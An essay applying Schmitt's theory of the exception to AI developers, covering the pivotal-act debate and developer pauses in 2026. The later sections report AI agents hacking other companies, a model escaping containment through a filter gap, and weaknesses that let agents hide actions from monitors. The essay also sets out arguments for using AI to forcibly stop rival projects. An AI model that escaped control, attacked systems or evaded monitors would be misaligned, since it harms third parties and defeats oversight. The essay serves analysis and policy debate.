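# AI Developers and Private Decisions on the Exception

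## What it means to decide on the exception, and which decisions of AI developers are in question

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer, and legal theorists still use his terms to debate emergency powers. He wrote his most influential books under the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 until Hitler took power in 1933. He used "exception" to mean a situation of extreme danger in which someone claims that the normal rules must give way. He argued that whoever decides on the exception is the sovereign, the holder of final authority in a state.

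Schmitt had princes, presidents and parliaments in mind. His question now also applies to companies, because a few private developers build the most capable AI models, and many people in and around those firms think AI could cause human extinction. A developer that takes this risk seriously may stop training its next model or withhold a finished one from the public. Some theorists go much further and want the first group with a safe and sufficiently powerful AI to use it to stop everyone else. People disagree about whether any of these is a decision on the exception in Schmitt's sense and, if so, whether a private company has any right to make it.

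### Schmitt's definition of sovereignty

Schmitt's *Political Theology*, published in March 1922, opens its first chapter with the definition "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He offered it as an alternative to the textbook definition of sovereignty as the highest, legally independent power. He observed that nobody disputes the textbook definition in the abstract, and that the disputes are over who decides, in an actual conflict, what public safety or the interest of the state requires.

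Carl Schmitt found the idea already in Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist. Bodin asked whether a prince's promises to the estates, the assemblies that represented his subjects, took away his sovereignty. He answered that the promises bind the prince in ordinary times but not under urgent necessity. If the prince had to consult a senate or the people before acting in such a case, Bodin reasoned, they could do without him, and rule would pass back and forth between them. Bodin therefore took the authority to suspend valid law as the real mark of a sovereign, and wanted to derive the other powers (making war, appointing officials, granting pardons) from it.

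The sovereign decides both whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do to end it. The political theorist Tracy B. Strong, in his foreword to the English edition, stresses that the sovereign must do both to create or recover a legal order when chaos threatens the existing one. But one decision can be subject to a check while the other is not, as in Schmitt's own example, article 48 of the Weimar constitution. The president declared the emergency, and the Reichstag, the German parliament, could demand its end at any time. Schmitt read the article as placing no such check on the president's choice of measures. Most jurists of the day rejected his reading and held that the president could suspend only the seven basic rights that the article listed.

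That split matters for AI because a developer may be the only party that knows what its newest model can do. This puts the developer in a strong position to judge whether there is a danger, but it does not follow that the developer may choose what everyone else has to do about it.

Schmitt also wrote that an exception requires authority that is unlimited in principle and the suspension of the whole existing order, so not every police measure or emergency decree qualifies. Some order survives, because the state still exists and its commands still have effect, but it is no longer an ordinary legal order. Anyone who applies the word to a company's product decisions uses it far more loosely than he did.

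### Why no rule can settle the matter in advance

Liberal constitutions try to control emergencies by describing them beforehand. Schmitt thought this must fail because legislators write general rules with ordinary conditions in view. They cannot foresee the details of an extreme emergency, so they cannot list the measures that will end it. In his view, a constitution can at most name the office that may act.

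In Schmitt's view, even naming an office in law does not settle who decides on the exception. German jurists of the imperial period had argued at length over matters the constitution did not provide for, and the argument always came down to who may act when the law does not specify this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt*, he held that a person or institution is sovereign if it can in fact suspend the law entirely and then use force outside the law to restore normal conditions, whether or not any legal text mentions that power.

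Schmitt's view rests on a general claim that a rule presupposes a normal state of affairs to which people can apply it. Contract law, for example, is not much use without working courts and a stable currency. Schmitt wrote that no rule applies to chaos, so somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal, and the rules cannot supply that judgment because applying them depends on it. He called sovereignty a monopoly on this final decision and expressly distinguished it from a monopoly on coercion. That distinction makes it possible to ask his question about a company, which has no police or army.

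One objection to Schmitt is that legislators can define an emergency, cap the powers that go with it, set a time limit and appoint a reviewer, as many have done. Schmitt answered that such limits make the question of sovereignty less pressing but don't remove it, because an emergency may arrive that fits none of the definitions. A harder objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Schmitt also sets out, is that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the law as a whole, yet those countries plainly have legal orders. The entry concludes that Schmitt cannot be describing what a legal system needs in order to exist. He must mean that a legal system without a sovereign to guarantee normal conditions lacks legitimacy, which is a much more contestable claim.

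The objection seems right. It is possible that nobody decides on the exception for AI, so we cannot infer that the companies do just because governments have not.

Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Academic rivals drove him from his position of power in 1936, and he never repented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still dispute whether one can separate his Weimar writings from the regime he later served.

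### Three kinds of decision

*The Captured Exception* (Harmonious Discourse, 2026) applies Schmitt's sentence to the United States government, whose letter of June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models. This report is instead about decisions that developers themselves make or might make.

The most drastic of these decisions is the pivotal act. The term comes from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems do what people want. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of that field, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict, so that researchers cannot stretch it to cover whatever they are working on. The entry explains it with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AI systems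 far more capable than any human, and a black ace means catastrophe. Dealing the deck one percent slower changes nothing important, and raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that turned the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. By this definition, using a limited AI to prevent anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence is a pivotal act, but curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market is not.

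That definition does not require force. Arbital's list also includes raising human intelligence far above its present ceiling, which a group might conceivably do within the law. This section concerns a narrower version, which Andrew Critch, a critic of the idea, describes most clearly. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he describes people who want an AI team to use its system to shut down, forcibly even if not violently, every other project in the world that aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the board. In a companion post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he discusses the stock example of a developer that intends to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. Critch prefers a pivotal process, in which many institutions, rather than a single actor, reach the same outcome in steps. He added in 2022 that successful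 AI developers did not seem to espouse the pivotal act, though this was one observer's impression. The forcible version is a proposal and does not describe anything a company has done.

A pause is a developer's decision to stop or delay its own training runs, or its own staff's use of a model. Its direct effects stay inside the company: chips sit idle or move to other work, and a product is delayed. In Arbital's deck-of-cards analogy, a pause of a few weeks by one developer slows the deal slightly, and even less if rivals speed up. If the company wrote down beforehand which test result would trigger the pause, it is applying a rule, but if managers stop because something alarms them that no policy covered, they are exercising the kind of judgment that interested Schmitt, though over a much smaller domain.

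A developer withholds a model when it judges the finished model too dangerous for general release and either keeps it in-house or gives it only to users it has picked. The developer almost always states publicly that its own model needs special treatment, which may be called a danger claim. Unlike a pause, selective release also lets the company choose which outsiders get a powerful tool.

### Four questions to put to any such decision

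A decision on the exception must rest on a claim of extreme danger, because Schmitt's exception is a case of extreme peril. A delay to save money does not qualify. Only the claim matters at this stage, so a developer who is mistaken about the danger, or insincere, can still be making this kind of decision.

One test of whether a decision is a decision on the exception is whether it sets aside a law or another binding rule. Strong gives the example of a study programme director who lets a student go to France although the student's grades fall short of the requirement. The director can make an exception only because there is a requirement, and in making it she affirms the requirement for everyone else. If no rule obliged a developer to do the opposite of what it did, it is hard to see what its decision would be an exception to.

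Is the decision final, or can someone review it? For Schmitt, the person whose emergency action is subject to no checks is the sovereign.

One test is whether the decision binds people who did not agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Schmitt notes that in a divided society, his sovereign inevitably sides with one group's idea of what is normal and is likely to suppress the others by force. A person who binds only himself does not impose on others in this way.

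| | Pivotal act (the forcible kind) | Pause | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it rest on a claim of extreme danger? | Yes: that someone else will otherwise build an AI that destroys humanity | Yes, when safety is the reason; developers also delay work for ordinary reasons | Yes: that the model is too dangerous for general release |
| Does it set aside a law or another binding rule? | Yes, many: laws against computer intrusion and the destruction of property, and the sovereignty of other states | No law; at most a contract or the company's own plans | No law; a company may keep its own product to itself |
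| Is it final, or can someone review it? | Final by design; a court could not undo it in time | Open to review inside the company, which can resume at any time | Open to review inside the company, which can release the model later |
| Does it bind people who did not agree to it? | Yes: rival developers first of all, and in effect everyone | No; rivals remain free to continue | No; others go without the model but may build or buy another |

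The answers for the pivotal act are easy and all point the same way. The other two columns need some qualification. "No law" describes the ordinary case, in which nobody has a legal right to the model. A company that withdraws a service customers have already paid for may well break its contracts, and the answer would change if a government passed a law obliging developers to hand over certain models.

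The table also oversimplifies review. A board can overrule managers who pause, but outsiders usually cannot make a company train or publish anything, so in one sense the company has the last word. Having the last word over one's own affairs is common and harmless, as when a baker decides not to open on Monday. It begins to resemble sovereignty only when combined with the power to set aside rules that bind other people.

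Reasonable people will disagree most about the last row. Withholding a model commands nobody, but it affects people who had no say in the decision. A hospital that might have used the model to find weaknesses in its own computers has to do without it, while a competitor on the approved list does not. One can argue that this disadvantages outsiders without commanding them. Schmitt might not have accepted that distinction so readily. In his preface to the second edition of *Political Theology*, dated November 1933, he wrote that deciding whether something is unpolitical is always a political decision. On that view, a developer that calls withholding a mere product decision has already taken a political position. His remark is rather broad, though, since it would also cover the baker, and a decision can be political without being a decision on the exception.

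There are five competing positions on these decisions. Advocates of the pivotal act hold that whoever can first stop everyone else from building dangerous AI should do so, lawfully or not, because nobody else will act in time. A more modest view is that developers should pause on their own judgment, since they see the danger earliest and risk only their own business by pausing. Defenders of public authority answer that only a government may declare an emergency, however much the companies know. Others distrust anyone's discretion and want rules, made in advance, that bind both companies and officials. Sceptics deny that these are decisions on the exception, because a company that pauses or withholds is making a decision about its own product and nobody has suspended any law.

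## The case for a pivotal act by whoever can carry it out

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" on Arbital in 2015. The best-known version of the argument for carrying one out is in his *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of reasons why he expected AI to kill everyone. Andrew Critch had criticized the idea two months earlier, and most of the arguments on both sides come from online exchanges in 2022.

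### What counts as pivotal

Arbital calls its strict definition of a pivotal act "guarded" because people are tempted to stretch it when somebody shows that their favourite project matters less than they had thought. They can nearly always answer that the project might still be relevant by some longer route. Arbital imagines an applicant for an AI safety grant who would rather write a paper he knows he can finish, on robotic cars that put truck drivers out of work. He can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to fall into an AI arms race. Every link may hold, but truck drivers' jobs are one of very many influences on how countries get on, so the paper changes almost nothing.

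A harder example is an AI so tightly confined that it can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would be safe and might advance mathematics, but the world would be in the same danger afterwards. Arbital contrasts this with an AI that copies the brains of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time, which Arbital considers enough to make the copying pivotal.

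The definition matters to AI designers because it sets the least their AI must be able to do. Arbital calls for a pivotal act such that an AI that does it and little else is far safer to build than one that can do anything. The AI must still be able to carry out the act, which rules out a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, even though the rock is perfectly safe.

People used the term loosely anyway. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a 2022 post, recalls that few people discussed the term before 2020. It spread after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. The post complains that most people learned the term from context and use it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply allows that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using the time. If a second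 plan will save humanity as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough. The stock example, destroying the world's AI chips, therefore doesn't meet the definition by itself, because the delay lasts only until others make new chips.

### The argument in four steps

1. An AI far more capable than people will kill everyone unless its makers have aligned it, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.
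2. A developer that builds its own AI safely, or decides not to build one, leaves other developers free to build an unsafe one.
3. Governments will not stop those other developers in time.
4. So the first developer whose AI is both safe and powerful enough to stop the others must use it to do so.

In support of the first step, Yudkowsky argues that engineers usually learn from their failures, but that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He adds that tests on weaker systems are of limited help, because some problems appear only in systems that are already dangerous. He thinks the outlook is so bad that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. The case for a pivotal act therefore depends heavily on the first step, because odds that can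 be acceptable to someone who regards extinction as nearly certain are monstrous to someone who puts the risk at one percent.

The second step concerns how fast others catch up. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five more groups would be able to. He argued that because chips are everywhere and published methods keep improving, an agreement among all the powerful groups would only delay the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He thought it would not help for a careful developer to build only weak, safe systems if Facebook's AI laboratory, his running example of a careless rival, would destroy the world six months later.

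He and his allies defended the third step mostly in replies to critics, and it became the most disputed. The fourth is partly a moral claim, because it assumes that a private group may break the law and override other people's rights to prevent a larger harm. In Schmitt's terms, the developer would decide both that an exception exists and what to do about it.

### Why supporters think nothing gentler would work

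Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that there are no "pivotal weak acts". People had looked for a milder act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous, and that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the passage, and Critch thinks it is correct. Yudkowsky reasons that if such an act took little ability, a developer could do it today without AI. It can't, because its rivals are about as capable as it is and don't want to be stopped. The act must therefore depend on an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves, so that AI's safety can't rest on its being weak. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers' precautions keep working.

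His example of an act that is too weak is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thought this would be cool but would save nobody.

The reasoning holds for private groups, since a company cannot simply stop its rivals now. But a government can close a data centre with a court order and some police officers, without superhuman AI. The lack of weak pivotal acts is therefore an argument for forcible private action only if governments will not use the powers they already have, which is the third step again.

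"Melt all GPUs" is the best-known example of a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky said plainly that he did not advocate it. He meant it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He would choose a different act, because machines that hunted down every chip would have to handle the complications of the open world, and an AI that ran them would be needlessly hard to align. He did not name the act he would choose because he believed that every act strong enough to work lay outside the range of publicly respectable ideas, and he wanted an example he could disown if anyone took offence.

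He openly says his example is a placeholder, so critics are arguing about an example that nobody proposes while the real proposal stays private. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* allowed that MIRI might have a workable plan and be withholding it because the details were dangerous, but wrote that outsiders have to give some weight to the possibility that the plan is a delusion.

Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, did name an act he preferred, which resembles Arbital's example of the fifty researchers. An AI would help build fast, faithful emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers would watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He thought this would be less destructive than attacking chips and, more importantly for him, that the AI it required would be easier to align. The usual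 objection is that anyone who could run human minds on computers would already have AI beyond the human level, so the emulations would come too late to prevent the danger.

An engineer in the discussion doubted that any of this was feasible. On his hardware projects, thinking of the solution had taken less than one percent of the effort, and the rest went into building, diagnosing failures and rebuilding. He argued that even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for factories and parts, and that the work might take years, cost billions and be noticed by competitors and governments. He cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He thought it had taken two states to build, for use against one target they knew in detail, and had destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to succeed against everyone at once. Another commenter replied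 that AI-designed technology might work more like living things, which copy themselves from cheap ingredients. That would shorten the delays, but the engineer pointed out that somebody would still have to build the first one.

### Critch's objections

Critch accepted the argument's premises that AGI could cause extinction and that, if other projects kept running, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. He had heard the argument from dozens of people, some joking but at least a dozen serious. He thought their reasoning had a gap and that they were wrong about what would follow from planning such an act.

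Critch began with the effects of the intention itself, before anyone could act on it. A developer that planned to shut down every other project by force would have to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. They would distrust outside collaborators, who would then stop cooperating. As the organisation grew, its members would also come to distrust new employees with conventional opinions, who might betray the plan. If the group did obtain a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressed to use it before competitors could close them down or prepare a defence, and that is a bad frame of mind for deciding whether their own AI is safe. In his later post Critch added that a chief executive who employs people ready to violate others' property for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against him.

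Rivals would also learn that the developer was prepared to break into their facilities, because employees change jobs and talk. The rivals would fear for their property and perhaps their own safety, and would race harder to finish first, which could help cause the reckless race the plan was meant to prevent.

Critch predicted these effects without describing an organisation that had experienced them or estimating how large they would be. But the mechanisms are familiar from other secretive and embattled groups, and it would be odd if they did not affect an AI developer.

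Critch's point about logic is simpler. Supporters start from the premise that somebody must stop unsafe projects and conclude that the group with the first AGI must stop them. Critch would change one word of the premise, so that it refers to what "the world" allows instead of what "the group" allows. A developer would probably produce other surprising capabilities well before it reached AGI, and it could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. The outsiders could then help to regulate. He saw many ways to do this without one company doing all the work or making all the judgment calls.

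Critch then separated two proposals that people often confuse. The first is that humanity should have some means of shutting down hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one irresponsibly. Critch supported this, though he preferred disabling machines to blowing them up. The second is that AI developers should be the ones who plan to build those tools, and he opposed it. A town may want a fire brigade that is entitled to break down doors without wanting every householder to buy an axe and plan to do the same. Critch also warned that if the developer's AI carried out the intervention, or even designed it, the AI might be deceiving its makers, who would then have given it the tools to attack the world's infrastructure.

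### Pivotal processes

Critch did not think the world could carry on as it was. In his second post, he illustrated his preferred pivotal process with an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. The network would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it under their own authority. He argued that the process would be safer because the change would come piecemeal, and easier because it would not alarm people about a plot to change the whole world. He conceded that it would require solving many coordination problems and did not claim that humanity would manage it.

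A commenter beneath the post, recognisably Yudkowsky, asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He called the arrangement a global dictatorship. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, and a proposal can sound milder merely because its sponsor has left it vague. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

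The criticism of the example is fair. Critch's network would need surveillance and force, even if he calls it a process. But in his version every state has to agree before the devices are installed on its territory, whereas whoever carries out a pivotal act asks nobody. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about force than about who may decide on it. An edit to Critch's first post supports this. He had written of "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the word blurred several different complaints into one. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and rewrote the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

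A second disagreement concerns how big changes happen. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* thought the concept misleads people because it makes them look for heroic deeds, when safety in complicated systems mostly comes from many small measures. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of protection at many points. He granted that commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody designs a plant around that possibility. Bensinger answered that relying on general maxims about complex systems means ignoring what we know about AGI in particular, which is an invention that will start to work on some particular day. He saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major, deliberate intervention.

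Neither of them could settle this by argument, because it depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or suddenly. If the danger grows gradually, frightening but survivable incidents will give regulators something to respond to. If it comes suddenly, many small safeguards may fail together.

### Whether governments would act

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the best-known reply to Critch's first post. Critch had suggested that developers could demonstrate frightening capabilities to win support for regulation. Wentworth pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other organism in ways that can make it more infectious or more deadly. The world had not banned it, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. Everyone understands what a plague is, and no vast industry profits from the experiments. He argued that AI is harder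 to regulate because its worst problems are hard to notice and the commercial incentive is enormous. Yudkowsky made the same point by daring Critch to get gain-of-function research banned, which ought to be vastly simpler, before they discussed the much more difficult case of AI.

The analogy is good, but one case proves little. Some readers replied that gain-of-function research does not feel dangerous to governments, whereas an AI that could overthrow them would. One of them argued that Covid-19 killed a great many people but on the whole left states stronger relative to their citizens. Another noted that the United States had already undertaken a costly and unprecedented policy of denying AI training chips to China, and had done nothing on that scale about risky virology. He took this as evidence that governments already treated AI as a different kind of problem. The chip policy does show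 that governments will act forcefully on AI when they see a rival involved. If anything, though, it is discouraging evidence about whether they would act together against a shared danger.

Wentworth also objected that listing the harms of planning a unilateral act was not enough to make Critch's case. He said Critch needed to show either that such an act would be so bad that we should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming at joint action by governments would reduce the chance of extinction about as much. Critch answered that Wentworth was still ignoring what leads up to the act, since nobody can build an organisation to perform it without frightening everyone else. Wentworth replied that he had allowed for this, and that aiming for a unilateral act still raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", which outweighed everything else.

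That is an extraordinary claim. Multiple orders of magnitude means at least a hundredfold, so even if a unilateral act were certain to succeed, the chance of success through governments could be at most one percent. If the unilateral act has only a one-in-ten chance, the chance through governments can be at most one in a thousand. Wentworth gave no calculation, and the whole comparison depends on how low the chance through governments is. But his demand for a comparison was reasonable, and Critch did not supply one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who shared Critch's dislike of unilateral action objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

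The commenter thought that Critch's opponents were not committing a fallacy. They were simply much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions.

Wentworth made the moral case with a thought experiment in which someone could release a harmless virus that made everybody immune to all other viruses. Waiting for governments to approve it would take at least a decade, and people would die in the meantime, so he thought that one should obviously release it. Many readers will find this persuasive, but the example assumes that the virus works as intended, and a developer about to use its AI on the world would have no such guarantee. Where several groups could each act alone, the most overconfident is the most likely to act first, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

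Another commenter defended a more modest rule: nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to perform one should do so. He argued that the team's position would be evidence that rivals were close behind and that regulation had failed, since it had not stopped the team itself. He doubted that such a norm would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will do so regardless. This version avoids Critch's worries about recruitment. It does less to reduce fear, because once the norm is public every developer has reason to suspect the others of holding it. It also leaves open what the team does afterward. Several critics thought that the team would have to become something like a world government to make the result last.

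### Whether people should discuss it at all

Bensinger disagreed with Critch mostly about stigma. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as something that decent people don't mention. He considered a case in which there is a 10 percent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. Making the subject shameful would then slightly improve the odds if no act is needed, but it would mean giving up entirely if one is. He would rather have capable people openly compare scenarios and fallback plans than decide beforehand that no such act could ever be needed.

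He also questioned the word "safer". A process with many participants may be less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to allow one. His example was the FDA's restriction of Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but allowed much greater harm from a lack of tests. Extra partners and steps could likewise slow the most careful AI project until a careless one overtook it.

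Critch wanted people to stop joking ambiguously about destroying chip factories and developers not to hold the intention, but he had not asked for silence. Still, Bensinger's worry was reasonable, because it is hard for a developer's employees to discuss an idea that no developer may hold. In the same exchange, Bensinger estimated that if humanity is saved, there is a 2 to 5 percent chance that a pivotal process will be how. His opponent gave about the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that each side publicly discuss the other's option as one worth evaluating.

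### MIRI's change of position, and the idea since

MIRI then turned to governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for an international ban on such development in their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

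In 2022 Yudkowsky had dismissed Critch's hopes for joint action as a fairy tale, but MIRI later came to see a treaty as the better bet, even if a poor one. A pivotal act needs an AI aligned well enough to carry out one enormous task, and MIRI had come to think that nobody would learn to build even that in time. If so, the first developer able to stop the others would be more likely to kill everyone in the attempt than to succeed. MIRI still accepted the use of force, but it moved the authority to use it from a developer to states acting under an agreement, which is close to the arrangement Critch had supported all along. Arbital had listed a unified world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of something that would matter on its billion-year scale.

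Not all sympathetic readers accepted MIRI's remedy. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, considered the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third, which contains the call for a shutdown. He expected the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrived, and thought this might alter the conclusion.

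In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* revived the idea of stopping rivals by force, this time for states. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival reaching for sole control of superintelligence, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter everyone from trying. The paper called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like the case for a pivotal act, it assumes that one party's AI project can threaten all the others, but the saboteur is a government and the aim is a standoff rather than a final win.

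On the forums where the argument began, its vocabulary has lasted better than support for the plan. Several posts in early 2025 still cited *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A May 2026 post cited *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* and proposed brain–computer interfaces to enhance human thinking, one of the peaceful items on Arbital's list.

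## The case for developers pausing on their own judgment

Developers can slow their own work without interfering with anyone else's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each did so more than once in 2026, and their chief executives publicly defended it. When OpenAI held back some of its training in August, Sam Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

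Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He prefers the term "pacing", by which he means taking enough time over each model to make it safe. A company that postpones a training run for that reason has still paused the run, even if it calls the decision pacing.

### Why the developer should decide

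The first argument is that developers know their models best. Their staff use a model for weeks or months before anyone outside can, and they hold the records of what it did. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A regulator would have had to learn this from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this evidence as one of two reasons for slowing down.

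A developer with good access may still fail to look in time, or to tell anyone. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected a break-in on its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among the year's incidents, along with Google's admission in September that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies the previous May. Google disclosed those attacks after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

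Defenders also point out that a pause is legal and reversible. A company that pauses because of a false alarm loses money and time, whereas a group that carried out a pivotal act for the same reason would have attacked the rest of the industry without cause. But the company cannot get the lost time back. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

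Legislation is also slow. In June 2026 Amodei complained that AI was advancing at "lightning pace" while policy moved very slowly, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In his essay that month he explained that Anthropic had not asked for detailed safety laws earlier because laws written in advance would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. The company instead supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and any serious incidents. Schmitt doubted for a similar reason that legislators could describe an emergency beforehand. Amodei's conclusion is much milder, since he expects good laws to become possible as evidence accumulates and wants companies to act in the meantime.

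By September, Amodei (2026) thought there was little time left. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This was a guess extrapolated from the Hugging Face attack, but anyone who finds it plausible can see why he would not wait for Congress.

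He also asked what a developer would do with the extra time. In his view, a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous AI. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. This is a sensible reason to slow down now rather than earlier, but a year or two is far more time than either company has taken on its own. The longest delay with a stated length in the table below is six weeks.

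### The pauses of 2026

The table uses two technical terms. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company and date | What it stopped | What prompted it | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
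| OpenAI, after 20 July | Internal use of its most advanced models where they could run code or reach the internet | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | No single end date; a significant number of Astra-related tasks were still on hold in mid-August | The evaluator METR studied the agents' behaviour in the attack; for the pause itself, OpenAI's account |
| Anthropic, from 23 July | Cybersecurity tests run with outside parties; also riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Probably its discovery that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's account |
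| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release; also its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence about Astra's abilities | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models, and internal use of them | A research model got limited access to the internet | 11 days | METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its systems earlier, but had not verified later repairs |
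| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | Outside evaluators had started work inside the company; a stock-market filing mentioned the delay |

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026). It then cut off much of its staff's use of its best models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the company let work resume in stages, starting with a more limited way of running code and then assessing tasks individually. OpenAI also set up a much smaller kind of pause, in which staff must stop any activity that automated monitors flag as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within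 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covered. The 30-minute rule leaves much less to discretion than the decision to halt a training run, so outsiders could audit it more easily.

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the measures it took that summer. The company publicly disclosed the three hacks on 30 July, a week after it stopped the outside tests. By then it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. The timing makes it very likely that the review and the halt were connected.

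The September pause is the best evidence that stopping can be useful. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filter that decides which internet addresses a computer may look up. According to the article's headline, OpenAI's kill switch also failed. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found ways to escape, move between machines and reach the live internet, and that the company made repairs before it resumed training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software relies on, so people with no connection to OpenAI benefited too.

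Outsiders had less information than OpenAI did. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

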